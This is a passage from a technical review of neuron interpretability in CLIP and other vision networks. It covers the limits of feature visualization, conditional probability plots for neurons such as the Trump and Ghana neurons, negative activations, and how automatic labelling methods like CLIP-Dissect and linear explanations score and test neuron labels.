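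They also checked an unmodified Inception v1. For each class, they made a visualization of the output unit, ran it through the network, and compared the activations in every layer with those for photographs. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A visualization of the cat unit therefore seems to activate it largely through different pathways than photographs of cats do.

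Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images, which is somewhat stronger than their result supports. Photographs of different classes share ordinary lighting and texture, which visualizations lack, so a picture with the right cat features could still score near 0. But scores are also low in layers that detect parts of objects, where one would hope for some agreement. The experiment tested ordinary visualizations of output units, so we don't know how faceted pictures of CLIP's neurons would score.

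Their mathematical argument applies more widely. A perfect visualization finds the image where a neuron's activation is highest, but knowing where a function peaks reveals little about its values elsewhere. They prove that for any rule that predicts a unit's activations from its highest and lowest points, there is a unit with those same two points for which the rule's worst error is at least half the unit's range. In the worst case, then, the rule does no better than always guessing the midpoint of the range. This holds even if one knows that the unit is piecewise linear, as units in ReLU networks are.

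The invented neuron that responds to Spider-Man at full strength and to tulips at 0.4, for example, has the same peak as a neuron that responds only to Spider-Man, so ordinary visualization can't distinguish them. Faceted visualization could, but only if somebody thought to try flowers. The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't establish how common such neurons are in real networks. But because they are possible, failing to find a second facet is weak evidence that a neuron is monosemantic. Finding two unrelated facets is much better evidence that it is polysemantic, provided that photographs confirm both. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore what a unit might do, not to confirm it, and always alongside dataset images.

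Newer methods make clearer pictures but rely more on information from outside the neuron. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimizes an image until the distribution of activations in several layers matches that of real reference images, instead of maximizing activation. For neurons inside the network, it weights each activation by its relevance to the neuron, much like the gradient term in the faceted formula. A separate CLIP model recognized the intended class in 66.6% of *VITAL*'s pictures for a ResNet-50, compared with 6.7% for the standard method and 69.1% for real photographs. For an inner neuron, however, the reference images are the patches that activate it most, so a facet missing from those patches will probably be missing from the picture.

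*DEXTER* (2025) goes further by generating the picture with a diffusion model, a trained image generator, and adjusting the prompt to raise the neuron's activation. The results are realistic, but *Feature Visualization* had already warned that learned image models make it unclear what comes from the network under study and what comes from the generator. This matters especially for the cat-or-car test, which treats a complete cat as evidence. A good image generator tends to produce complete cats, so it might well produce one for a neuron that responds only to eyes.

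### Results on CLIP's vision transformers

In 2021, Goh and colleagues had trouble making feature visualization work on the largest CLIP models, and they didn't know why. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues got it to work on two CLIP vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32. Both are base-sized, so this success doesn't explain the earlier trouble with the largest models.

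Ghiasi and colleagues succeeded in visualizing MLP units, which they measured after the GELU and summed over all patches of the image. The same technique failed on the keys, queries and values, the vectors that attention uses to compare patches and pass information between them. It also failed on the inputs to the attention layers, which come from the residual stream, especially in deep layers. They ran these comparisons mainly on a ViT-B/16 trained as an ordinary classifier, not on CLIP. They attribute the failures to crowding, because these vectors have only 768 entries, while each MLP layer has 3,072 units. Another possible explanation is that the vectors lack a privileged basis. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because MLP layers have both more units and a privileged basis. Either explanation would make residual-stream coordinates poor candidates for monosemantic neurons.

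Among the CLIP units that worked, one in layer 10 produced a picture of what look like skulls beside tombstones. The ImageNet photographs that activated it most included bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons. Another unit produced a picture of a disco ball, and its top photographs showed loudspeakers, boomboxes, a record player and a performer. Ghiasi and colleagues read these as units for morbidity and music, which seems reasonable, but "music" is their summary of the photographs and doesn't follow from a disco ball. The picture for a third unit was badly misleading on its own. It showed a crowd of people, while the photographs that activated the unit most showed many copies of the same object, whatever the object was.

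We can't tell from these examples how many MLP units are clean, because the researchers selected them and printed only seven of the ten strongest photographs for the morbidity and music units. They also took their exemplars from ImageNet, which is organized by object, so we don't know whether the morbidity unit responds to the written word "death" the way the Spider-Man neuron responds to "spider".

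By 2025, researchers could make better visualizations of transformers. On a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet, CLIP recognized 68.2% of the pictures that Görgün and colleagues made, compared with 1.7% for the standard method. They left CLIP's own transformers for future work. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined CLIP across all its layers. It had people judge units from the images and patches that activated them most, without synthesizing any. This avoids the artifacts of optimization, but it again leaves out whatever activates a unit only weakly.

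## Does a neuron keep to its concept below its strongest activations?

Exemplars and visualizations show what a neuron responds to near its peak. To study weaker responses too, Goh and colleagues sorted pictures that activated three of CLIP's ResNet channels weakly, moderately and strongly. At strong activations, each channel responded to one subject. At lower levels, two shifted to related subjects, and the third responded mostly to a different kind of picture. Three neurons are too few to show how common either pattern is, but work on other networks suggests that few neurons keep to one concept at every activation level.

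### Sorting pictures at every level

The team used conditional probability plots, which show what share of the images at each level of activation belongs to each category. Nick Cammarata, who made the plots, followed four steps:

1. Run a large set of images through CLIP and record the neuron's activation for each one.
2. Divide the range between the lowest and highest activation into levels of equal width, and take the same number of images from each level.
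3. Sort these images into categories by hand, without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron.
4. Plot each category's share of the images at each level.

Each activation level supplies the same number of images because an ordinary random sample would contain almost no strong activations. Finding enough images for the most extreme levels required checking millions. The labeller doesn't see the activations, so they can't count an ambiguous picture as a match just because the neuron fired strongly for it. But the choice of categories still depended on a hypothesis about each neuron, and a broad category makes a neuron look more monosemantic than a narrow one does.

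### Trump, mental illness and Ghana

Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images for the Donald Trump neuron. Of the images that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% related to Trump. The neuron responds strongly to photographs, caricatures and effigies of him, and to political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. It responds more weakly to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. These weaker responses also carry information, because CLIP has no separate neuron for most of the people it recognizes. According to Goh and colleagues, the Trump neuron contributes to how CLIP represents Pence. Over its whole range, the neuron's subject is therefore closer to "Trump and his circle" than to Trump alone.

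The mental illness neuron also departs from its concept at weaker activations. It responds most strongly to images of words such as "depression", "anxiety", "therapy" and "psycho". Pictures of drugs, sad or stressed faces and the names of negative emotions activate it more weakly, and in the low to middle range it mostly represents ordinary sadness and similar feelings. Someone who labelled it from the images that activate it most and used it to flag pictures about mental illness would also flag many pictures of people who were merely unhappy.

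The third neuron responds more strongly to the word "Ghana" than to any other country's name. Goh and colleagues call it the East Africa neuron, although Ghana is in West Africa. The team labelled more than 400 images for it. The strongest activations came from flags, country names, maps, and the logos of television networks and phone companies. Medium activations came mostly from pictures of people of African descent, and the neuron seemed to be responding to ethnicity. It was the first neuron the team had studied closely whose medium and strong activations came from such distinctly different kinds of picture.

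Goh and colleagues suggest that ethnicity is weak evidence of where a picture comes from but is present in every picture of a person, while a flag is strong evidence but rare. If so, the neuron could still have a single subject. For example, if it adds up evidence that a picture is about Africa, and a face adds 1 while a flag adds 5, its weak activations will be faces and its strong ones flags. Alternatively, it may respond separately to national symbols and to ethnicity. The plot can't distinguish these explanations, but testing the neuron on photographs of Black people in Chicago might. If visible signs of Chicago lowered its response, that would favour the single subject. If they made no difference, the neuron would be responding to ethnicity itself, and the label "Ghana" would be wrong for most of the pictures that activate it.

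### Precision without recall

Precision is the share of images above some activation threshold that show a concept. Recall is the share of all images of the concept that are above the threshold. A conditional probability plot shows precision but not recall.

Suppose 100 images activate a neuron above a threshold and 90 of them show the concept, but the dataset contains 3,000 images of the concept. Precision is 90% and recall is 90/3,000, or 3%. The plot would look excellent, although the neuron misses 97% of the concept's images. If the dataset has a million images, the 2,910 missed images are only 0.3% of those below the threshold, so someone who labelled 50 random images from below the threshold would have an 86% chance of seeing none of them.

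One could try to measure recall by labelling more of the weak activations, but small labelling errors would badly distort the result. If the labeller wrongly marked 1% of the 997,000 other images as showing the concept, the apparent recall would fall from 3% to 0.7%. An earlier study, *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), introduced hand-labelled plots of this type for a curve detector in Inception v1. It gave this kind of error as a reason for not reporting recall. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions.

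It is easier to choose a concept first and then measure the neuron's responses to it. For the Trump neuron, Goh and colleagues searched the web for photographs of 11 people giving speeches, including Nelson Mandela and Trump, and recorded the median activation for each person. Grouping the photographs by person keeps weak responses from being lost among unrelated pictures. The responses matched the researchers' intuitions about how closely each person was associated with Trump. However, the photographs were all clear views of faces, so the test doesn't show how often the neuron misses Trump in a crowd or in profile.

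A neuron that fires for only a few pictures of Trump and for nothing else has poor recall, but it is still monosemantic. It would fail the stricter if-and-only-if definition in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, though, and would be a poor tool for finding Trump in pictures. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) reports this problem in AlexNet, an early image classifier. Precision gave misleadingly high estimates of how selective its units were, and the most selective units missed many of their objects, raised many false alarms, or both.

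### How much the weaker activations count

The plots can also make a neuron look more monosemantic than it is, because every activation level has the same width even though the number of images falls roughly exponentially as activation rises. Suppose 1,000 images have activations between 10 and 20, 100 have activations between 20 and 30, and 11 are above 30. If the concept appears in 40%, 70% and 90% of the images in these groups, respectively, the plot suggests a share of roughly 67%, the average of the three, but only 43% of all 1,111 images show the concept.

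Counting every image equally may understate how well the neuron keeps to its concept, since a weak activation usually has less influence on later layers. Cammarata and colleagues therefore also weighted each image by its activation. If the activations in the example average 13, 23 and 34, weighting raises the concept's share only from 43% to 46%, because the weak group is so large. For the real curve detector, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the weighted total. Some of the remaining images contained faint curves that the labeller had missed, so the true share was probably higher.

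A more direct approach is to switch a neuron off and measure what changes. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero and measured how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each image. The network was trained on ImageNet and is not a CLIP model. On average, the 10% of images that activated a channel most accounted for 31% of its total effect, and the top half accounted for 77%. The top 100 images, which some labelling methods rely on, made up 0.2% of the set and accounted for 1.5% of the effect. Strong activations therefore have more influence per image, but most of a channel's effect comes from images that activate it less strongly.

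Oikarinen and Weng also automated the plots, using ImageNet's labels instead of sorting images by hand. One channel responded to birds at nearly every activation level, but the kind of bird varied with the level. Another responded to snow and skiing when it fired strongly and to dog-like animals when it fired less strongly. Sled dogs may connect the two, but a label taken from the strongest activations would leave out the dogs.

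Channels like the second one may be common. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) describes concepts across the whole activation range for 128 randomly chosen units in two networks other than CLIP. About 85% of the units were polysemantic, and the other 15% responded to related concepts at every level. An earlier study that covered only the highest activations found 31% to be polysemantic. Part of the increase comes from checking more of the range, which gives each unit more chances to count as polysemantic. The method divides the range into five parts and describes each one separately. If each part had a 31% chance of containing unrelated concepts, independently of the others, 84% of units would have at least one mixed part. The parts are surely not independent, so this calculation doesn't account for the whole increase. Still, the 85%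 figure doesn't show that weak activations are more mixed than strong ones.

Some changes at lower activation levels are between related concepts. The same study found that in layers with a ReLU, weak activations often correspond to general things such as buildings or sky, and stronger ones to more specific objects. The Trump neuron, which responds to politicians around Trump at lower levels and to Trump himself at higher ones, is closer to this pattern than to the example of snow and dogs.

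Beyond the three case studies, the best evidence on CLIP is indirect. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) found in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* that people became much worse at predicting the responses of units in a CLIP ResNet-50 when the test images came from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top.

### Tests with drawn images

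Researchers who draw their own images know exactly what each one contains and can make as many examples of a concept as they need. They can also separate things that usually appear together in photographs.

Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, used this approach on a ResNet-type CLIP. They made 495,000 images of 11 colour words, each written in ten other colours on nine backgrounds, with 500 variations in font, size and position. One image might show the word "red" in blue letters on yellow. If a neuron responds to the word "red" in these images, the colour of the letters can't be the reason. Some neurons responded to a colour, others to its written name, and a smaller group to both, as one would expect of a multimodal colour neuron. Goh and colleagues had described one such neuron, which fires for yellow things and for images of the words "yellow", "banana"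 and "lemon".

The study provides less evidence about weak activations, because it classified neurons by the images that activated them most. It also excluded any neuron whose strongest response to the drawn images was less than half its strongest response to ImageNet photographs. A neuron that responds strongly to fire engines and weakly to the word "red" would therefore not count as a colour neuron.

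Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, tested a CLIP vision transformer, ViT-L/14, on 500 drawings of simple objects. Each drawing had one to five objects, each with one of five shapes, six colours and five positions. For every unit, they took the 30 drawings that activated it most and counted how often each of these 16 features appeared. They then calculated the entropy of the counts, −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ, where aᵢ is feature i's share of the total. Entropy is low when a few features dominate.

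Low entropy is not the same as responding to one feature, however, because every object has a shape, a colour and a position. If each drawing had one object, a perfect circle detector would score 2.23 (using natural logarithms), not far below the 2.77 of a unit with no preferences. A unit that responded only to red circles would appear more selective, with a score of 1.64. The researchers therefore also looked at what the low-entropy units responded to. Unit 563 in the 16th block responded to circles, squares and pink, but only weakly to a triangle on its own. The researchers concluded that many units represent several features. The high-entropy units showed no clear pattern, but they may respond to things that the drawings didn't contain.

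The researchers' units were the 1,024 numbers that each MLP adds to the residual stream, or 24,576 across the 24 blocks, not the hidden units that follow the GELU. These numbers use the same axes as the residual stream, where mixed responses are normal, so they provide little evidence about whether the hidden MLP units are monosemantic. Sharing units also seems to have only modest practical consequences. Pairs of features that shared more units lay closer together in CLIP's output, and a simple classifier confused them more often, but the researchers describe the correlation as weak.

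### Below zero

A ResNet channel's value before the ReLU can be negative. Cammarata discovered that these negative values are often interpretable too. The images with the most negative values for the Trump neuron included the musicians Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game *Fortnite*, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. Only four of the labelled images concerned Black or gay rights, so the team collected 20 more from a web search. These reliably gave values of roughly −3 to −6 standard deviations. For the mental illness neuron, the most negative images showed exercise, sports and music events. For the Ghana neuron, many showed military vehicles and handguns.

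The ReLU turns every negative value into zero, so such a neuron's output is not a scale with Trump at one end and civil rights at the other. The later layers receive the same signal from a rainbow flag as from any other picture with a value of zero or below. A negative contribution changes the output only when something else in the picture pushes the neuron above zero. Suppose Trump's face adds 20 and a rainbow flag subtracts 5. The flag alone then gives 0, as a blank wall might, but a picture with both gives 15 instead of 20.

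MLP units in a transformer behave in nearly the same way, since a GELU's output never falls below about −0.17. Residual-stream coordinates have no such lower bound, and a value of −6 reaches the later layers as easily as 6. A coordinate could therefore represent one concept with large positive values and another with large negative values, and exemplars taken only from the positive end would miss the second concept.

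Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, studied this kind of suppression in three image classifiers trained on ImageNet (VGG19, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16), but not in CLIP. They define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to a picture lowers the neuron's activation. This can happen when the neuron has a negative weight from a detector of the concept and a positive input from something else.

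To test for suppression, researchers pasted a small patch into a corner of the 100 images that activated each channel most. In ResNet-50, a random patch lowered the average activation from 0.18 to 0.16, while a patch chosen for having produced one of the channel's lowest values lowered it to 0.03. The difference between the two kinds of patch was statistically significant for 2,036 of 2,048 channels in ResNet-50, all 512 in VGG19 and 615 of 768 units in ViT-B/16. Suppression is therefore widespread in these models, but the counts don't measure its size. The definition is also easy to satisfy, because almost any neuron has some negative weights.

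Hardly any neuron would qualify as monosemantic if suppression counted against it, so it seems more reasonable to ask what the suppression does. Hesse and colleagues found channels that respond to features of one dog breed, such as the Border collie, and are suppressed by those of a similar one, such as the Leonberger. This suppression makes the channel more specific to its concept. The Trump neuron's negative response to *Fortnite* is harder to explain this way, since the two are hard to confuse. Goh and colleagues measured the neuron's response to the negative images on their own, so it isn't clear how much such content affects the neuron when it is active. One could find out by pasting rainbow flags and *Fortnite* characters into photographs of Trump and measuring how far the activation falls.

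## What do automatic labelling methods say, and can one label describe a neuron?

Most automatic labelling methods give a neuron one word or phrase that fits the images that activate it most. This works well for neurons that detect one thing. If a neuron mixes two concepts, the label will usually be either a broader word that covers both or the name of just one, so it won't show that the neuron responds to both. CLIP's neurons pose an extra difficulty because many of these methods use CLIP itself to choose the label. Newer methods allow several labels or test a label against the neuron's behaviour, but researchers have hardly tried them on CLIP's own neurons.

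### How CLIP-Dissect chooses a label

Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) uses images in which people have marked the pixels that show each concept. It measures how well the strongest 0.5% of a ResNet channel's activations overlap with those pixels, and an overlap of 4% is enough to count the channel as a detector of the concept. The method can't find concepts that nobody marked. MILAN (2022) avoids this limit to a fixed list of concepts by training a model to caption a neuron's exemplars, but people first have to write example captions to train it on. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) needs neither kind of human labelling because it uses CLIP to match images with words. It labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under 4 minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and over 4 hours for Network Dissection.

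CLIP-Dissect has three steps:

1. Run a set of probing images and a list of words, usually the 20,000 most common in English, through CLIP. Compute the similarity of every image with every word, which gives a matrix with a row for each image and a column for each word.
2. Run the same images through the network under study and record how strongly each one activates the neuron.
3. Compare the neuron's activations with each word's column in the matrix, and use the best-matching word as the label.

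The result depends heavily on how one makes the comparison in the third step. Cosine similarity gave the right label for only 15.9% of the neurons in one test, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. The best of the four measures that Oikarinen and Weng tried, SoftWPMI (soft weighted pointwise mutual information), gave the right label for 95% of them. The score of a word t is

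score(t) = Σᵢ log(1 + mᵢ(pᵢ(t) − 1)) − λ log p(t)

Here pᵢ(t) is the probability CLIP gives to word t for image i, out of all the words in the list. The membership probability mᵢ is the probability that image i is a genuine example of what the neuron detects. If mᵢ is 1, the image contributes log pᵢ(t), and if mᵢ is 0, it contributes log 1 = 0. Oikarinen and Weng set mᵢ to 0.998 for the image that activates the neuron most, lowered it steadily to 0.97 for the hundredth, and used 0 for all the others, so the label depends only on the top 100 images.

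The last part of the formula is a prior term, used with λ = 1. Here p(t) is the average of how well the word fits each neuron in the layer. The score is therefore the logarithm of the ratio between how well the word fits this neuron and how well it fits the layer's neurons on average.

### A neuron for ships and cars

Suppose a neuron's top 100 images show 60 ships and 40 cars, spread evenly through the ranking, and CLIP gives the word "ship" a probability of 1 for every ship and 0 for every car. The ships contribute nothing to the sum. Each car contributes log(1 − mᵢ), which ranges from −6.2 at the top of the ranking to −3.5 at the bottom and averages −4.3. The 40 cars bring the score for "ship" to about −173, before the prior term.

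Now suppose CLIP gives "vehicle" a probability of 0.2 for every image. Each image contributes log(1 − 0.8mᵢ), or about −1.55, for a total of −155. "Vehicle" therefore scores higher than "ship", even though its probability is low for every image. (The probabilities for each image must add up to 1, so the probability of "ship" would have to be reduced to make room for "vehicle", which would lower its score further.) Anyone reading the label will assume that the neuron detects vehicles in general, but it may ignore trains and bicycles.

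The prior term favours words that fit few other neurons, which normally counts against broad words like "vehicle". Whether it changes the label depends on the rest of the layer. Suppose the layer has 2,048 neurons, and "ship" perfectly fits one that responds only to ships. The average fit of "ship" is then at least 1/2,048, and its logarithm is at least −7.6. The average fit of "vehicle" is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0. The prior term can therefore reduce the gap of 18 by at most 7.6, and the label is still "vehicle".

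However, if no other neuron in the layer responds to ships, the average fit of "ship" is very small, and subtracting its logarithm raises the score for "ship" to 7.6. The score for "vehicle" stays far below zero as long as some other neuron fits it well. The neuron is then labelled "ship", which leaves out the cars. The same neuron can therefore get a different label depending on what other neurons in the layer detect, and neither label shows that it responds to both cars and ships.

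Real probabilities are much less extreme. With Oikarinen and Weng's settings, a word whose cosine similarity with an image is 0.1 higher than another word's gets only 2.7 times the probability. Because the probability is spread over 20,000 words, even the best match usually gets well under 1%. When the values are this small, the sum behaves roughly like a weighted average of the word's probabilities, in which the top image counts about 15 times as much as the hundredth. Failing to match the 40 cars therefore lowers the score of "ship" much less than in the example. A broad word scores higher only if it fits better on average, though the method still returns only one word.

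### How accurate the labels are

The 95% figure comes from the output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. These units are convenient to test because each has a known correct label, the name of the class it was trained to detect. But the word list contained only the 1,000 class names, so the correct label was always among the options. When Oikarinen and Weng took the probing images from CIFAR-100, a set of small images with different categories, accuracy fell to 46.2%. More importantly, training pushes each output unit to detect a single class, so the test gives little evidence about how well the method labels neurons that respond to several concepts.

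Hidden neurons have no known correct labels, so two evaluators judged whether each label matched the ten images that activated its neuron most. They rated 500 randomly chosen neurons from two networks, the ResNet-50 and a smaller ResNet trained to recognize places. Oikarinen and Weng report that the labels were a good match for 65.5% of neurons, but this figure is an average score that counts "yes" as 1 point, "maybe" as half a point and "no" as 0. The evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of neurons, and most of their disagreements involved a "maybe".

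In a larger study, paid online raters gave the labels an average of 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5. Randomly chosen words still averaged 2.61, so raters seem to be generous. A moderately good rating is therefore weak evidence that a label is right.

Both studies checked the labels only against the strongest activations. In an appendix, Oikarinen and Weng also show images sampled from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations for the neurons with the highest scores. The labels usually matched the images from the top 0.1%, but many images from the top 1% and 5% were only loosely related to the label. Labels for colours held up better than labels for objects. Some of the decline is inevitable, because the probing images include few examples of each object. ImageNet's validation set, for example, has 50,000 images but only 50 per class, so even for a perfect detector of one class, at most 50 of the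 2,500 images in the top 5% would match the label.

In another appendix, Oikarinen and Weng use the score to decide whether a neuron is interpretable at all. They chose a cut-off of 0.16 because neurons above it got an average rating of 0.75 from the evaluators, while those below it got 0.53. By this standard, 77.8% of the neurons in the ResNet-50 and 69.7% of those in the smaller network are interpretable. The first figure is close to the 76% that Goh and colleagues found by hand in CLIP, but the agreement means little because the networks are different and a different target rating would have given a different percentage. A high score also doesn't make a neuron monosemantic, since a broad word can fit a mixture of ships and cars quite well.

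### Labelling CLIP with CLIP

None of these networks was a CLIP model, so the labels came from a separate model. When CLIP labels its own neurons, any confusion in the network can also affect the labels. This might happen with the neuron that responds to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues suggested that CLIP may still have trouble telling the two words apart in some pictures. If so, the labelling model might give "actor" a high probability for pictures of the word "velociraptor". With a probability of 0.9 for all 100 images, "actor" would score about −10 before the prior term, far better than the −173 for "ship". The neuron would then seem to respond only to actors, because the labelling model makes the same mistake as the neuron.

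A label can also depend on what CLIP associates with the probing images, as well as on what they show. Using images that included no birds, Oikarinen and Weng still got the right species for 22 of the 59 output units that detect birds. One unit got the label "little blue heron" from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. If the neuron being labelled belongs to CLIP, its associations may come from the same training data, so agreement between the neuron and the label is weaker evidence that the label is right.

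*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková et al., 2025) applied CLIP-Dissect to a CLIP vision transformer and three other transformers of the same size. It labelled the 768 numbers that each block's MLP adds to the residual stream, not the hidden MLP units, so the results cover the axes where mixed responses are most likely. In all four networks, early layers had many units for colours and textures, and later layers had more for objects and living things. In CLIP's late layers, an unusually high share of the reliably labelled units, about 25%, were for activities. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest this is because captions often describe what people are doing.

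Dorszewski and colleagues counted a label as reliable if its score was above the average for its layer. About 309 of the 768 units (40%) in each CLIP layer passed. This doesn't measure how many of CLIP's units are interpretable, because some units in any layer will score above its average, even if all of them are unclear. The other three transformers had almost the same number, between 317 and 331. The researchers acknowledge that giving each unit one label assumes some degree of monosemanticity, but they don't list the circularity as a limitation.

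Their results suggest that using CLIP to label its own units doesn't inflate the scores much overall. If it did, CLIP's units should score higher than those of other networks. But they averaged 0.17, the same as two of the other transformers and lower than the 0.21 of DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions. This circular labelling could still hide individual mixtures, since a few dozen conjoined neurons would barely affect the average.

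One way to reduce the problem is to use a different model as the labeller. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) used Mobile-CLIP to label sparse autoencoder features, instead of neurons, in four CLIP vision transformers. It then looked for features that had a large influence on CLIP's output but matched none of the expected labels well. It found hundreds, many of them linked to ambiguous words, compound nouns or text in the picture.

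Their approach uses a poor label as a reason to look more closely. But Mobile-CLIP also learned to match images with captions, so it may well share some of CLIP's confusions, particularly those that come from language. A network like DINOv2 would give a more independent measure of whether two groups of pictures look alike. However, it couldn't name the groups, and it might separate a photograph of a spider from the written word "spider", even though the two belong together in a multimodal neuron.

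### Labels with several concepts

The obvious way to label a mixed neuron is to name more than one concept. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes two ways to do this. Compositional Explanations, an extension of Network Dissection, searches for logical combinations such as "cat OR dog". Linear explanations, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced in 2024, use weighted sums such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. A logical combination treats a neuron as either on or off, while a weighted sum can also show that one concept activates it more strongly than another.

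To find the weights, Oikarinen and Weng estimate how likely each concept is to be present in each image, using either human labels or SigLIP, a newer model similar to CLIP. They look for a short weighted sum of these estimates that predicts the neuron's activation on all the images, not just the 100 that activate it most. The search adds one concept at a time and stops at ten, or earlier if another concept would hardly improve the prediction. For the ResNet-50 channel that mixes snow with dogs, the explanation begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled.

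Oikarinen and Weng tested explanations by using them to predict activations on images they had set aside. They argue that the model making these predictions should not be the one that wrote the explanation, because two copies of the same model could share a misunderstanding and still get a high score. They therefore used a different, more powerful version of SigLIP for the test. The same argument applies to CLIP labelling its own neurons. Here are the average correlations between predicted and actual activations for neurons near the end of three networks, none of them a CLIP model:

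| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Linear explanations with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

This comparison favours linear explanations, since they are fitted to the whole activation range and CLIP-Dissect isn't. Even so, a single word clearly leaves out a lot. Several concepts do too, because a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in a neuron's activation. In a stricter test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced the ResNet-50's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much of the network's performance remained. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than using the neuron's average activation, linear explanations scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect 0.02.

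A neuron whose explanation lists several concepts may still have only one meaning. "Snowmobile", "ski" and "sled" belong to one theme, and a bird detector might need several species to describe it well. Someone still has to decide which concepts belong together. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) automates this decision with Describe-and-Dissect, which can give a neuron several labels but drops any that are too similar to the best ones. One neuron got labels for polka dots and for metal textures, both mainly in black and white. But the method uses CLIP to measure how similar the labels are, so which concepts count as distinct again depends on CLIP. Gandelsman and colleagues also describe each neuron with several phrases, but these summarize the neuron's effect on CLIP's output instead of the images that activate it.

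### Sorting exemplars into groups

Another approach is to look for separate groups among a neuron's exemplars before naming anything. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) splits the exemplars into two clusters and calls a neuron more polysemantic the more the clusters' average directions differ. This agreed better with people's judgments than measuring how much more alike the images become after the split, which is the approach *PURE* takes. (The MonoSemanticity score needs no clusters, since it averages the similarity of pairs of images, weighted by activation.)

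Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to check whether such groups are more distinct than chance would produce, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They took the 50 image patches that activated each channel most, converted them to vectors with CLIP, and sorted them into two to five clusters. They then asked three questions:

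- Are the clusters well separated?
- Do they correspond to different ImageNet classes?
- Does CLIP find one clear name for each cluster?

For each question, they compared the result with a null baseline, the result expected if there were no real structure. They converted each comparison into a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance, and multiplied the three numbers, so a neuron with no structure should score about 0.125. The index distinguished real channels in the last group of layers from the baseline almost perfectly, and these channels scored higher than those in the previous group.

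Gupta and Kumar's baseline for the first question doesn't work as described. They rotated all 50 vectors together at random, which leaves the distances between them unchanged. The clusters should therefore be as well separated as before, apart from small differences in where the clustering program starts. Yet Gupta and Kumar report that this part of the index separated real channels from the baseline perfectly, which could not happen if the rotations were the only difference. A better baseline would be 50 patches that activate a random direction in the same layer, which would show how distinct the clusters are when no particular neuron is involved.

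The rankings were also unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 gave a ranking that correlated with the original at only 0.42. Scores for how clearly CLIP could name the clusters correlated at only 0.21 between two of CLIP's text encoders. The second correlation is especially relevant to CLIP's own neurons, because it suggests that whether two meanings seem distinct depends a lot on the choice of CLIP model.

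Gupta and Kumar also tested ten high-scoring channels by replacing the patch that activated each channel most. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation, while one from the channel's other cluster lowered it. They interpret this as evidence that the clusters are real features that drive the channel. However, all the patches in both clusters were among the 50 that activated the channel most. If the channel responds to either of two concepts, a patch showing either one should activate it about as strongly. The drop suggests that the channel's response to the second cluster depends partly on the patches' original surroundings, which the swap removes.

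### Why labels change with the images

A neuron can also get a different label when only the images used to label it change. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) measured this in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* by bootstrapping, or drawing new sets of images at random from the original set, with repeats allowed. Each new set leaves out about 37% of the original images. They labelled each neuron 100 times, using a new set each time, and counted how often its most common label appeared.

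With CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet-50, a neuron's most common label appeared in 66.9% of runs on average. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained as a classifier, it appeared in only 51.2%, and it took about six different labels per neuron to cover 90% of the runs. Network Dissection was more stable on both networks but much less stable on ConvNeXt, where its most common label appeared in only 27.8% of runs.

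Unstable labels could be a sign of polysemanticity. The neuron for ships and cars might be labelled "ship" in some runs and "vehicle" in others. But a monosemantic neuron can also get unstable labels if several words describe it equally well. When Yan and colleagues increased the number of images from 100 to 50,000, the label of one neuron went from "merchandising" to "slogan" and then to "signage", which could all describe the same pictures of shop signs. The label of another went from "python" to "sculpture", "reptiles" and back to "python". The label frequencies alone don't show whether the alternatives are related, so one would have to check this separately.

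Yan and colleagues also prove that the set of most frequent labels is likely to contain the right one, assuming that the concept list contains a single correct concept and that this concept fits the neuron better than every other by some margin. These assumptions are reasonable for a monosemantic neuron, but a neuron that responds equally to ships and cars violates the second. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the neurons for which a set of labels would be most useful.

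### Testing a label

Many studies check a label by asking whether it fits the neuron's exemplars. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that this check can't detect a label that is too broad. In its example, a neuron responds only to pets. All the neuron's exemplars show animals, so the label "animal" gets a perfect score, just as "pet" does.

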